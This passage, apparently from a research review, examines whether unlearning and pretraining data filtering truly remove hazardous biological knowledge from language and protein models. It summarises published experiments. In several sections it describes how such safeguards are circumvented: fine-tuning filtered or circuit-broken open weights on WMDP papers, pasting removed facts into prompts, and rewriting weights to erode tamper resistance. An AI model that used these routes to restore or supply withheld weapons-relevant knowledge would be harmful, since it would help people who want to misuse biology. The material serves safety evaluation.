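On Qwen, the smallest cut to the supporting facts gave most of the benefit with much less damage. The tradeoff was harsher on Gemma, where removal either left many chains in place or changed the model's answers to about 80% of nearby questions. With plain gradient ascent, removing all the supporting facts also reduced Gemma's score on a general reasoning test to zero.

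In the first row of the table, removing only the targets already weakened many of the chains, so the method must have damaged other facts as well. A model retrained without the target sentences would probably still have those facts. An unlearned model can therefore look safer than the retrained one simply because the method was imprecise.

Forgetting also weakened as the number of targets increased. The score for broken chains, averaged over the five methods on Qwen, fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.92 with 100 and 0.73 with 200. Wang and colleagues suggest that the search may have missed more of the chains for the added targets. Hazardous knowledge in a field such as virology would involve far more than 200 facts, and its supporting facts would include much of ordinary biology.

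### Do models make these deductions themselves?

Wu et al. and Wang et al. score a model only on which facts it still has, not on whether it can combine them, since a person could do that instead. A model that can combine the facts on its own is more dangerous, because the user doesn't need to know which facts to ask for.

This ability is called out-of-context reasoning, which means drawing a conclusion from facts spread across training documents when none of them is in the prompt. In *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) found very little of it. They invented people with names like BlissfulHarbor and XenoGlimmer and gave them random birth years between 1991 and 2010. A model might learn from one training example that BlissfulHarbor was born in 2010 and from another that XenoGlimmer was born the same year as BlissfulHarbor.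 They then asked the model for XenoGlimmer's birth year.

Llama 2 13B, an open model from 2023, scored 5%, the score expected from guessing among twenty years, even though it had learned the individual facts well enough to answer more than 90% of questions about them. Placing the two facts side by side in the training text raised the score only to 6%. With both facts in the prompt instead, the model scored 100%. On five similar tasks, it scored close to chance after training and between 85% and 100% with the facts in the prompt. Other models of about the same size also showed little ability to combine facts they had learned.

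To find the cause, Hu and colleagues trained the model on worked examples of the deduction. This made no significant difference, so a lack of reasoning skill was probably not the main problem. They also trained it to write down the relevant facts before answering. This helped when it had to recall two people's birth years and compare them, but not when it had to recall who shared a birth year with whom. The model apparently had trouble retrieving the right facts from its weights.

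These results are out of date, because current models are far more capable and many write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Even Llama 2 could reliably combine facts that were in the text it was working from, and a fact that a model recalls and writes down becomes part of that text. Reasoning before answering should therefore make it much easier to deduce a removed fact from those that remain, provided the model recalls the right ones. A user can also ask for each supporting fact separately and paste the answers into a new prompt.

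### Hints scattered over the training data

In Hu and colleagues' test, the training data stated each supporting fact outright. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, asked whether models can also learn a fact from examples that each reveal almost nothing about it. In their best-known task, they gave Paris the code name City 50337 and trained a chat model further on its distances and directions from known cities. One example might state that City 50337 is 11,800 kilometres from Santiago. The team used only cities at least 2,000 kilometres away and added random errors to the distances. None of the examples named Paris, but together they contained enough information to identify it.

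When asked to name the city after training, GPT-3.5 was right 56% of the time, averaged over five hidden cities. It could also use what it had inferred. When asked which of five foods is commonly eaten in the hidden city, with the wrong options taken from nearby countries, it gave the correct answer a probability of 57%, against 20% for guessing. It did this without writing out any reasoning.

The other four tasks had the same structure, with varying success:

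| Task | What the training examples contained | What the model had to infer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distances and directions from known cities | Which city it was | GPT-3.5 named the city 56% of the time |
| Coins | One coin flip at a time | How biased each coin was | Low accuracy, but the models' probabilities told a bias of 0.7 from 0.8 for 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5 and all 8 of GPT-4 |
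| Functions | One input and output at a time | A rule such as "add 14" | GPT-3.5 could define most of the simple rules but struggled with more complex ones |
| Mixture of functions | Inputs and outputs from two unnamed rules | Which two rules | GPT-3.5 did poorly, though better than the baseline |
| Parity | Whether sums of hidden zeros and ones were odd or even | Each hidden value | GPT-3.5 gave the right value a probability of 80% on average |

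GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the team gave both models (they left out Functions because of the cost). In the Locations task, GPT-4's typical error in predicting distances was about 180 kilometres, compared with about 280 for GPT-3.5.

The experiments behind these successes and Hu and colleagues' failures tested different abilities, so the results need not conflict. Each hidden city appeared in 5,045 training examples, all of which pushed the model towards the same answer. To answer the birth-year question, the model had to find two particular statements and join them. Gradual training may be better suited to estimating one thing from a large amount of weak evidence. The comparison with prompting supports this explanation. When Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the distance examples in GPT-3.5's prompt instead of training on them, and did not let it reason in writing,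 it did no better than the baseline.

How far this result applies to hazardous facts depends on what the model already knew. GPT-3.5 still knew about Paris, so it only had to connect a new label with a familiar city, and it relied heavily on that familiarity. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 tended to answer Istanbul, even when the examples included distances to nearby Turkish cities. A model that had to infer an obscure fact might likewise settle on a better-known wrong one. The Functions task provides some evidence to the contrary, because models also learned rules such as "add 883", which they had probably rarely seen before.

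In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested a third kind of inference, from an observation to its best explanation. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three invented chatbots. Pangolin always answers in German, Albatross gives wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training data included no examples of the chatbots talking. The team then started a conversation in which the model appeared to have given answers typical of one chatbot, and asked the model its name.

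GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time after one or more answers in German. It did so 49% of the time with no examples, so the German answers account for only part of that figure. It failed to identify the other two chatbots, and it became less likely to call itself Axolotl after answers full of vowels. GPT-4o mini identified none of the three.

In a second experiment, training on a description of a behaviour made that behaviour easier for GPT-4o to learn. The team trained the model in seven rounds on answers with more and more words beginning with vowels. A version already trained on the description of Axolotl reached in four rounds the level that an ordinary version reached in seven. GPT-4o mini again showed no significant difference. Documents that only describe a dangerous skill could in principle make it easier to train a model to perform that skill later.

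GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at connecting scattered evidence, and GPT-4o was better than GPT-4o mini. This suggests that the ability grows with general capability. If it does, the failures of these four models, all from 2024 or earlier, are weak evidence that today's models would fail too.

### Facts supplied in the prompt

In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term "ununlearning" for the return of removed knowledge through the prompt. Language models can use information and learn new tasks from their prompt without any change to their weights. A model retrained from scratch can do this too, so ununlearning can occur even after exact unlearning. Shumailov and colleagues concluded that developers would still need to filter content while the model is in use.

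Hu and colleagues' birth-year task shows how large the difference can be. The same model went from 5% to 100% when two short facts were included in its prompt. But some knowledge is harder to supply in a prompt. Including the distance examples from Treutlein and colleagues' work did not help GPT-3.5, and the newer GPT-4o did better than GPT-3.5 but still worse than a model trained on the examples. A user can paste in a missing fact more easily than the results of long experience with a subject.

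Retraining equivalence requires the developer to leave this route open. One outcome the definition compares is answering correctly after reading certain facts, so the unlearned model must do this about as often as the retrained one. A method that left the model unable to use hazardous facts in its prompt would therefore fail the test.

The risk that a user will supply the missing facts in the prompt matters less when the user can't obtain them. But a model that can search the web may find them and add them to its own prompt. Removing public information from a model's weights therefore achieves little unless the developer also controls what the model can look up.

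### From single facts to a dangerous ability

Most of these experiments ask for one fact at a time, such as a parent, a birth year or a city. Causing serious harm usually takes many facts that have to fit together, and one mistake can spoil the result. Suppose a task depends on ten removed facts and a model infers each of them correctly with probability 0.56, the rate at which GPT-3.5 named the hidden city. If the errors are independent, it gets all ten right with probability

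0.56^10 ≈ 0.003, or about 0.3%.

The probability of getting all ten facts right is very sensitive to the rate for each fact. At 0.95 instead of 0.56, it is about 60%. Real errors would not be independent, and a user could check some of the answers elsewhere. Still, the calculation shows why a newer model can quite suddenly do well on a chain of inferences that an older model did poorly on.

The experimenters also made sure that the answer could be worked out from the remaining data. Distances from hundreds of cities are enough to fix a location, and the family rules guarantee that the right relationships imply the target. There is no such guarantee for hazardous knowledge. Some of it, such as formulas that a capable student could derive from chemistry lessons, follows from general principles that a developer needs to keep. Retraining offers the least protection against this kind of knowledge.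 Other facts come from measurement or trial and error. If only the deleted documents reported such a result, a model can't deduce it from the rest, although it might be able to suggest how to repeat the experiment. Retraining without those documents should work much better for these facts.

Practical skill is harder to judge. If a skill depends on hands-on experience that nobody has written down, neither the original model nor the retrained one could have learned it from text. When text does teach a skill, a model may go a little beyond its examples. Synthetic mathematical word problems made up 0.09% of the training data for Bordt and Pawelczyk's model, which could then solve some problems that needed more steps than any it had seen. The gain was small, and adding up quantities in a word problem is very different from laboratory work. But the result suggests that a model retrained without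 the most advanced examples of a skill may still somewhat exceed the level of the examples that remain.

Realistic training data could make inference either harder or easier than it was in these tests. Treutlein and colleagues built datasets in which nearly every example was relevant, whereas the hints in ordinary training data are scattered among many irrelevant documents. But they note that more varied data might help a model make connections. They thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to show this ability in situations that matter for safety, which would require much more complex inferences.

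The question was still open two years later, when Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) asked in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* whether unsafe capabilities can emerge in practice from harmless data that a filter has approved. They expect the most useful evidence to come from making realistic changes to the training data of leading models and measuring what the models can then do.

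## How ignorant are language models trained from scratch on filtered data?

Data filtering removes unwanted material from the training data before training begins. Suppose a developer trains one model on a whole dataset and another on only the data a filter lets through. The second is the retrained model for a forget set containing everything the filter removed. Its behaviour shows what perfect retraining equivalence would achieve, because an unlearned model that met that standard would have to behave almost identically to it.

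Experimenters usually replace the removed documents with others so that both models train on the same amount of text. This departs slightly from the definition, which leaves the forget set out without replacing it.

### Withholding a subject from a 6.9-billion-weight model

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) describe an unusually detailed experiment of this kind. They trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights, each on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from web pages. The final training phase used the other 50 billion, which included more research papers, encyclopedia articles and worked questions. The models differed only in what a filter had removed from their training data.

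The filter looked for the kind of biology that the WMDP biosecurity questions test. WMDP's makers supply 24,453 research papers on these subjects, and the team used them to build two stages:

- A keyword list of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from the papers. The filter flags any document that contains at least two of them.
- A classifier, a small model trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, which reads the flagged documents and decides which ones to remove.

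The "strong" filter used only the keyword list and removed every flagged document, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main phase and 9.36% in the final phase. The "weak" filter did the same in the main phase but added the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 4.96%. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training, even with both the keyword list and the classifier running throughout.

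The keyword list was deliberately broad. It included terms such as "inactivated vaccine" and "memory B cells", which are common in ordinary medical writing. It flagged about 98% of the relevant test documents, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were relevant, depending on the test set.

### What the filtered models still knew

Scores on the original WMDP biosecurity questions overstate what models know. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and three other language models could all answer 405 of the questions from the options alone. O'Brien and colleagues dropped those, which left 868 multiple-choice questions. They also made a completion test from 1,076 of the original questions, in which the prompt doesn't list the options. The model's choice is whichever of the four answers it assigns the highest probability. Guessing scores 25% on both tests.

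| Filter | Multiple choice | Completion | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong: keywords in both phases | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak: classifier added in the final phase | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Keywords and classifier in both phases | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

With about a thousand questions, luck can move a score by a point or two, so all the filtered models' completion scores are consistent with guessing, but their multiple-choice scores are not. The weak filter removed only half of the unfiltered model's advantage over chance on the multiple-choice test, since (43.0 − 34.0) / (43.0 − 25) = 0.5.

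The filter could also have removed some multiple-choice questions, leaving the filtered models with less training on that format. To check whether this explained the gap in scores, the team trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one further on nearly 100,000 multiple-choice documents on other subjects. Both gained about two points and the gap stayed the same, so it was probably due to a difference in knowledge.

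It is less clear why the filtered models still beat chance on multiple choice. They may have learned some of the material from documents the filter missed. They may also have used general biology to rule out implausible options, a mild form of the inference discussed in the last section. Or they may have relied on quirks of wording in the questions that remained after the 405 easy ones were removed. O'Brien and colleagues lean towards this last explanation for a related result, in which tampering with the models' internal activity raised their multiple-choice scores but not their completion scores. Recognising a right answer among four is easier than producing one, so the completion test is probably closer to what a malicious user would need.

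Whatever the cause, an unlearned model would have to keep roughly this leftover score to satisfy retraining equivalence.

Filtering caused little loss of general ability. The model trained with the weak filter had almost the same MMLU score, and its higher average comes mostly from one reading test, so it is not good evidence that filtering improves a model. But these tests would miss some kinds of damage. When the team scored biology separately, they left out virology and medical genetics because these overlap with the filtered material, so we don't know how much a virologist with a legitimate question would lose.

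### Teaching the knowledge back

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on material of their choice. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the same WMDP papers they had used to build the filter. Two passes through the papers totaled about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, and took 17 hours on two processors.

The filtered models learned from this but still did noticeably worse on the biosecurity questions than the unfiltered model. The team compared them with a model trained on all the data and then treated with circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal activity when it processes a chosen topic. The treated model scored lower than the filtered models on multiple choice before any fine-tuning, but after a small amount of fine-tuning it was back near the unfiltered model's score.

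When the team fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text instead of biology papers, circuit breaking still quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores did not change.

Yoon and colleagues recommend this check, which gives a model harmless extra training. The result supports retraining as a standard because it revealed a difference that the initial scores did not show. On the multiple-choice test alone, the treated model looked more ignorant than the retrained one. A developer who aimed only for a low score would have chosen the treated model and published it, even though almost anyone could restore its knowledge.

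The models' resistance to fine-tuning is modest in absolute terms. The fine-tuning data was about 0.06% of the original training data, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone equipped to run 100 steps could easily run thousands more. They expect good data to be harder to obtain than computing power. WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make, and they are only a fairly harmless stand-in for hazardous material. But the attackers who worry people most might already have good data. EleutherAI, which led the training, describes the models in its post *Deep Ignorance* as resistant to tampering rather than robust, and does not expect filtering to withstand unlimited fine-tuning on good material.

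Missing information may not be the only reason the filtered models recovered slowly. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that the filtered models' advantage under one limited attack could shrink or reverse when the attacker first rewrote some of the weights in an equivalent form. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning restored almost all of the performance that filtered protein models had lost.

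A model can also be more resistant to relearning than a retrained model, which has never learned the subject but can still be trained on it. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) made medical knowledge harder to restore than filtering alone did by also suppressing it during the original training. Requiring equivalence to the retrained model would rule out that extra protection.

### Giving a filtered model the missing text

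O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtered models can use information they never learned. They took 1,000 abstracts from the WMDP papers and had another language model write a multiple-choice question about each. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert to answer unaided but trivial for a non-expert who had read the abstract. They tested each model twice, once without the abstracts and once with the relevant abstract in the prompt.

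The filtered model scored close to chance without the abstracts and slightly below the unfiltered model when given them. EleutherAI suggests that the unfiltered model did better because it could combine the abstracts with what it had learned in training.

A model retrained without a hazardous subject had little difficulty answering questions about it when the prompt supplied the relevant passage, a route the last section described in principle. Filtering had removed facts about the subject but left enough general biology and reading ability to understand a research abstract. The test was easy, though, because the prompt always contained exactly the right passage and the model only had to find the answer in it. A user with a real project would have to find many passages and fit them together, and the experiment did not test whether a filtered model could help with that.

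Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from using the abstracts. But every combination of defences failed when the team fine-tuned the models and then gave them the abstracts.

O'Brien and colleagues note that if a search tool can find the missing text, the user could usually have found it without the model. They also see a possible benefit for companies that keep their weights private, which could train one filtered model and connect it to a database of sensitive research only for trusted scientists.

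### A smaller effect at Anthropic

Anthropic ran a similar experiment at about the same time, reported in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker et al., 2025). The company trained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and the other on data from which a classifier had removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

With the filter they chose, the score on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Their headline figure of a 33% reduction refers to the part of the score above chance:

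(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 0.33.

Each score has a margin of 0.4 points, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to two-fifths. Scores for general knowledge, prose and code did not fall significantly, and the results for mathematics were too noisy to interpret.

By the same measure, the weak filter in *Deep Ignorance* achieved a reduction of 50% on multiple choice and 84% on completion. The comparison is rough, because the two teams used different data, filters and questions. Anthropic's unfiltered model also scored only 8.7 points above chance, so there was little knowledge for a filter to remove. If Anthropic's test included questions that a model can answer from the options alone, no filter could have removed that part of the score.

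Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier can do well in testing and still make a poor filter. They compared several classifiers on artificial documents, some harmful and some harmless. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model given written instructions about what to flag, did best. It was too expensive to run on the whole dataset, so they tried it as a second step after a smaller classifier. The two-step filter slightly raised the WMDP score instead of reducing it. They suspect that real training documents differ too much from the artificial ones. The smaller classifier did better alone, and it produced the results above.

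They did not test whether fine-tuning could restore the lost knowledge, and recommended that later work should.

### Removing words instead of documents

A filter that removes whole documents also removes unrelated text, such as the rest of a farming news story that mentions a disease in one sentence. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried removing only the relevant tokens.

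Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a harmless stand-in and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping the rest of biology. They trained a classifier to label each token as medical or not from the words on both sides of it, since a word like "virus" can be a medical or a computing term. They then tried two ways of filtering. In one, the model could read the medical tokens but did not learn to predict them. In the other, they also replaced those tokens with a placeholder, so the model never saw them.

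The team trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights and measured how well each predicted the text of medical articles. They then estimated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict the same text equally well. To match the largest model trained with placeholders, an unfiltered model would need about one 7,000th of that model's training computation, which they call a 7,000-fold slowdown. Removing whole documents gave a slowdown of about 30-fold. With both methods, the slowdown grew as the models got larger.

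The figure means that the filtered model was about as good at medical text as a far smaller unfiltered one trained with a 7,000th of the computation. It doesn't mean that an attacker would need 7,000 times as much computation to restore the knowledge. When training data grows in proportion to model size, computation grows roughly with the square of that size, so a 7,000th of the computation would correspond to a model about 84 times smaller, with some 20 million weights. That is below the range that Rathi and Radford describe, so the exact figure probably relies on extending a trend line.

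Their other tests gave similar results. On questions from Indian and American medical examinations, the largest filtered models scored close to chance. The models trained with token filtering did slightly worse on biology than the unfiltered model but no worse on other subjects. They also answered common health questions in their own words, and another language model rated their answers about ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's. One filtered model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

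Ignorance of a subject might make it harder to train a model to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with placeholders refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and still answered ordinary questions. But the model trained on data with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Models trained with token filtering could apparently distinguish unfamiliar subjects from familiar ones, which is enough for a simple refusal. They were worse at distinguishing between unfamiliar subjects, such as neurology and infectious disease.

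Models trained on filtered data were clearly harder to restore than unlearned models, but the size of the advantage varied a great deal. Rathi and Radford measured how much medical text each model needed to reach the unfiltered model's level. For the largest models, token filtering with placeholders required 13 times as much text as RMU, the unlearning method that Li and colleagues introduced with WMDP. Filtering whole documents required only 1.5 times as much as RMU. *Deep Ignorance* also filtered whole documents and found more than a tenfold advantage over circuit breaking. The unlearning methods, subjects and criteria for recovery all differed, so no single figure describes how much more durable a retrained model is.

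The effect of model size also depends on the measure. Larger filtered models fell further behind their unfiltered counterparts at predicting medical text, but they needed less fine-tuning, as a share of the original training, to catch up. With RMU, that share also fell as models got larger, and it fell more steeply.

### Material that escapes the filter

No filter catches everything, so the retain set of a filtered model always contains some unwanted material. Rathi and Radford measured the effect of such mistakes by randomly flipping some of their classifier's labels. Even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective, and further increases had progressively smaller effects. The 7,000-fold figure itself came from an imperfect filter, since their best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens.

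A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing anything even slightly suspicious. Rathi and Radford tried this with models of up to 521 million weights and found that stricter filtering could produce a good balance between lost and retained knowledge if the model was large enough. A larger model can learn the subjects the developer wants to keep from the remaining text. But the stricter filters also made the models somewhat worse at everything.

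Language models can learn from small fragments of text. In 2019, Radford and others trained the language model GPT-2 on English documents, a few of which contained short passages of French, and the model picked up some basic French. A filter that checked only the main language of each document would have missed those passages. Similarly, a filter for hazardous documents could miss a single hazardous paragraph in a long, harmless article.

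Filters also miss material that isn't about the subject but still helps a model learn it. Rathi and Radford trained their classifier to recognise medical content as a proxy for whatever makes a model better at medicine, though some influential text may contain no medical knowledge. Their classifier follows the narrower reading of F_full, which covers only examples about the concept. Their results suggest that filtering on this reading can keep small models from learning much medicine, because removing recognisably medical tokens brought examination scores close to chance.

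It is uncertain whether this holds for larger models. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, since a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. A filter that misses 2% of the relevant documents may be good enough for one generation of models but not for the next. Casper and colleagues leave open whether models that learn more from each example will need more extensive filtering.

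### Subjects and behaviours that are harder to filter

Filtering seems to work better on broad technical subjects than on simple behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites early evidence that filtering does more to prevent complex harms, such as help with weapons development, than to stop a model from producing offensive text.

O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and other harmful content. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones, and a prompt containing a few examples of bad behaviour could lead them to behave badly too. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small part of the training data, so a model that has never seen it can't easily come up with it. But insulting someone or agreeing to a harmful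 request requires no special knowledge. A model can put an insult together from ordinary language, which a filter cannot remove.

Their explanation is speculative, but if it is right, filtering would also have trouble preventing abilities that a model can build from common skills, such as offensive hacking, which Casper and colleagues list among the open questions.

Very narrow subjects may also be difficult to filter out. Casper and colleagues report that filtering whole fields of science or engineering has produced more durable results than filtering niche scientific topics. One possible reason is that a model can work out more of a narrow topic from the rest of its field, which the filter leaves in the training data.

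### What developers report

Rathi and Radford report that most leading developers do some filtering, but outsiders can seldom judge its effect from what the developers publish. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed such public accounts in 2025 and found none that gave precise details of what a company had removed, how much, or how it had measured success. Casper and colleagues mention that OpenAI's filtering was ineffective on its open model gpt-oss. They add that missing details make it hard to tell why one attempt works and another doesn't.

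Filtering for safety could still be limited in late 2026. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, sensitive personal information and sexual content from a new model's training data, and leaves filters designed for individual harms to future work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) listed shared filters for weapons-related content among its research priorities for biological and chemical security.

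Anthropic has since called filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with one fixed set of capabilities. A hospital laboratory would get the same model as an anonymous member of the public, although the removed knowledge may be useful to the laboratory and dangerous in the other person's hands. Any standard based on a single retrained model has the same drawback.

### From small models to large ones

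The strongest results come from models much weaker than those people now use. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs only until the unfiltered version passed 50% on the original biosecurity questions, and did not turn them into chat models. Rathi and Radford's largest model is about a quarter the size of O'Brien's. A $476,000 computing contract covered all of O'Brien and colleagues' training runs, which is little for a large company but explains why few outside groups have repeated the work.

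The evidence is mixed on whether filtering works better on larger models. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtering became more effective as models grew over a roughly thirtyfold range of sizes. A larger model gets better at everything in its training data, so the gap widens between a model trained on all the data and one trained on only part of it. But more capable models also seem better at inferring missing facts, and current models can search for information and reason at length before answering. None of the filtered models in these experiments could do much of either.

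A low score from a small filtered model is good evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, but weaker evidence that a leading model trained on the same filtered data would lack it too. To test this, a developer would have to train a large model on filtered data, let it reason and use tools, and compare it with an unfiltered model on multi-step tasks.

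## What do protein and genome models learn about viruses left out of their training data?

Models of protein and genome sequences are usually much smaller than leading language models, so a research group can afford to train many versions from scratch. Researchers can also use them to test directly whether a model can infer what was removed from its training data. Viral proteins use the same building blocks as other proteins and obey the same physics, so a model might learn about them from the millions of sequences that remain after a developer removes the viral ones.

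### What the models predict

A protein is a chain of amino acids. Living things mostly use twenty kinds, so biologists can write the chain as a string of letters. A protein language model learns to predict hidden letters in these strings from the rest. EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3* describes a model of this type that also predicts hidden parts of a protein's structure and function. Genome models learn from DNA in a similar way. Evo 2, for example, learns to predict the next letter of a DNA sequence, which *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* compares to predicting the next word in a sentence.

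These predictions can indicate what a mutation does, because evolution tends to eliminate changes that stop a protein from working. A change that the model finds improbable is more likely to be harmful. To score the replacement of amino acid a by amino acid b, researchers hide that position in the chain and calculate

score = log p(b) − log p(a),

where p is the probability the model assigns after reading the rest of the chain. If it gives the original amino acid a probability of 0.60 and the replacement 0.03, the score is log 0.05, or about −3.0. The researchers then rank many mutations by their scores and compare the result with a ranking from laboratory measurements. A Spearman correlation of 1 means that the two rankings agree perfectly, and one of 0 means that they are unrelated.

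### Why Evo 2 and ESM3-open exclude viruses

Evo 2 was trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA from all the main branches of life, and anyone can download its weights. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues explain in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that they left out viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi) because they did not want to hand out a tool for designing viruses that cause human disease. They kept viruses that infect only bacteria.

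The exclusion seemed to work. Evo 2 predicted the excluded genomes poorly, and its scores for mutations in human viruses did not correlate with laboratory measurements. When Brixi and colleagues tried to make it generate proteins from such viruses, the results were close to random. But they warned that training the model further for a specific task might get around the exclusion.

As a similar precaution, EvolutionaryScale removed a large set of viral proteins from the training data of ESM3-open, the small version of ESM3 that it released to the public. This made the model substantially worse at predicting the effects of viral mutations but hardly affected its predictions for other proteins.

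### Training with and without viruses at five sizes

To find out how much a model can learn about viruses from everything else, researchers need pairs of models that differ only in the filter. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues trained such pairs for *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They used the design of ESM-2, an older protein model, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights, and a collection of nearly 50 million protein sequences. Each of their four filters removes everything that the narrower ones do:

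| Filter | Proteins removed | Share of sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 3 | From virus families that infect humans | 0.11% |
| Tier 2 | From virus families that infect any eukaryote | 0.26% |
| Tier 1 | From all viruses | 0.88% |
| Tier 0 | From all viruses, plus similar proteins from other organisms | 4.77% |

Each filtered model is the model that retraining would produce if the forget set were the proteins its filter removed. At the largest size, the team trained models only on the full data and with each of the two broadest filters.

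Three tests required the models to predict hidden amino acids in proteins absent from their training data, rank the effects of mutations, and supply the information needed to tell which distant parts of a chain touch once the protein folds. The table shows how the tier-1 filter changed the results on viral proteins in the first two tests. Error is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the correct amino acid, so a positive change in error means worse predictions.

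| Model size (weights) | Change in error on hidden amino acids | Change in correlation on mutation effects |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | +0.006 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | +0.019 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | +0.074 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | +0.125 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | +0.173 | −0.124 |

An increase of 0.173 means that the filtered model typically gives the correct amino acid a probability about 16% lower than the unfiltered model, since e^−0.173 ≈ 0.84. The drops in performance on mutation effects are statistically significant only for the two largest sizes. On the folding test, the tier-1 filter lowered precision on viral proteins by 1.6 percentage points at 150 million weights and 2.8 points at 3 billion. Performance on non-viral proteins barely changed in the first two tests and rose slightly at some sizes in the third.

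The gap grew with size, as it did in Rathi and Radford's experiments with medical text. But the filtered models did not stand still. Between the smallest and the largest size, the unfiltered model's correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 and the filtered model's by 0.071:

0.071 / 0.196 ≈ 0.36.

On viral proteins, the filtered model improved about 36% as much from scaling as the unfiltered model did, compared with 99% on non-viral proteins. Its training data contained no proteins labelled as viral. A developer who looked only at the gap between the two models would conclude that the filter worked better at every step up in size, even though the filtered model was also getting better at the task the filter was meant to keep it from learning.

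The 36% figure is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 13% to 60%. That interval doesn't account for random variation between training runs, because Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model of each kind. They also stopped training earlier than ESM-2's developers did. The gap in predicting hidden amino acids was still growing when they stopped, so longer training would probably have widened it.

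### What the remaining proteins teach

An example can carry a concept by being about it or by teaching a model about it. Tier 1 removes proteins that come from viruses. Tier 0 also removes about 1.9 million proteins that come from other organisms but resemble viral ones, and so may teach a model about viruses without being about them.

Removing these non-viral relatives made no measurable difference to the smallest model, but it raised the largest model's error on viral proteins by a further 0.086, about half the increase from removing the viral proteins themselves. The larger models had evidently learned a good deal about viruses from the relatives. This supports the concern that filtering out only recognisable examples will leave more knowledge behind as models improve.

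Enlarging the forget set hardly changed the average error on non-viral proteins, whereas in the chemistry example, removing everything that contributed would have taken out the school curriculum. But considerable damage to the non-viral relatives of viral proteins would barely affect that average, because the team measured it on a random sample of non-viral proteins, and only about 4% of non-viral sequences are such relatives.

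The models learned surprisingly little about viruses from other viruses. When the team removed some virus families from the training data for the 650-million-weight model, its predictions got worse mainly for those families. The narrowest filter, which removed one sequence in 900, worsened predictions almost two-thirds as much as the broadest filter did.

Among the viral families with enough test sequences to measure, retroviruses account for about 78% of the largest tier-1 model's added error on hidden amino acids. The model's correlation on mutation effects also fell most on retroviruses, by an average of 0.342 across their six datasets. The average fall across all 31 viral datasets was 0.124, which implies an average of about 0.07 on the other 25.

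The small losses on other families don't prove that the model had inferred what was missing. The unfiltered models predicted retroviruses best, and in general the largest models lost more on families that their unfiltered versions predicted well. On some of the other families, the unfiltered model may have predicted too poorly for filtering to make it much worse.

At the two largest model sizes, filtering harmed predictions of stability (whether a mutated protein holds its shape) less than predictions of fitness (how well it functions). One plausible reason is that the physics of folding is the same for every protein, whereas what a viral protein has to do depends on the virus and its host. Only six of the viral datasets measure stability, so the comparison is tentative.

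### Further training on permitted data

A developer who releases a filtered model might expect it to stay ignorant of what was filtered out when users train it further on ordinary, permitted data. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtered language models did stay ignorant after further training on Wikipedia. Maiwald and colleagues ran a harder test, in which the permitted data taught the skill they were testing.

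They trained the largest tier-0 model further on 122 datasets of laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins, then tested it on 18 datasets of viral mutations. They did the same with the unfiltered model, and ran everything three times. They kept similar proteins on the same side of the split between training and testing so that the models could not succeed by recognising close relatives.

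The filtered model's average correlation on the viral datasets rose from 0.141 to 0.214. Before this training, the unfiltered model had scored 0.257, which makes the share of the original gap that the filtered model closed

(0.214 − 0.141) / (0.257 − 0.141) = 0.073 / 0.116 ≈ 0.63.

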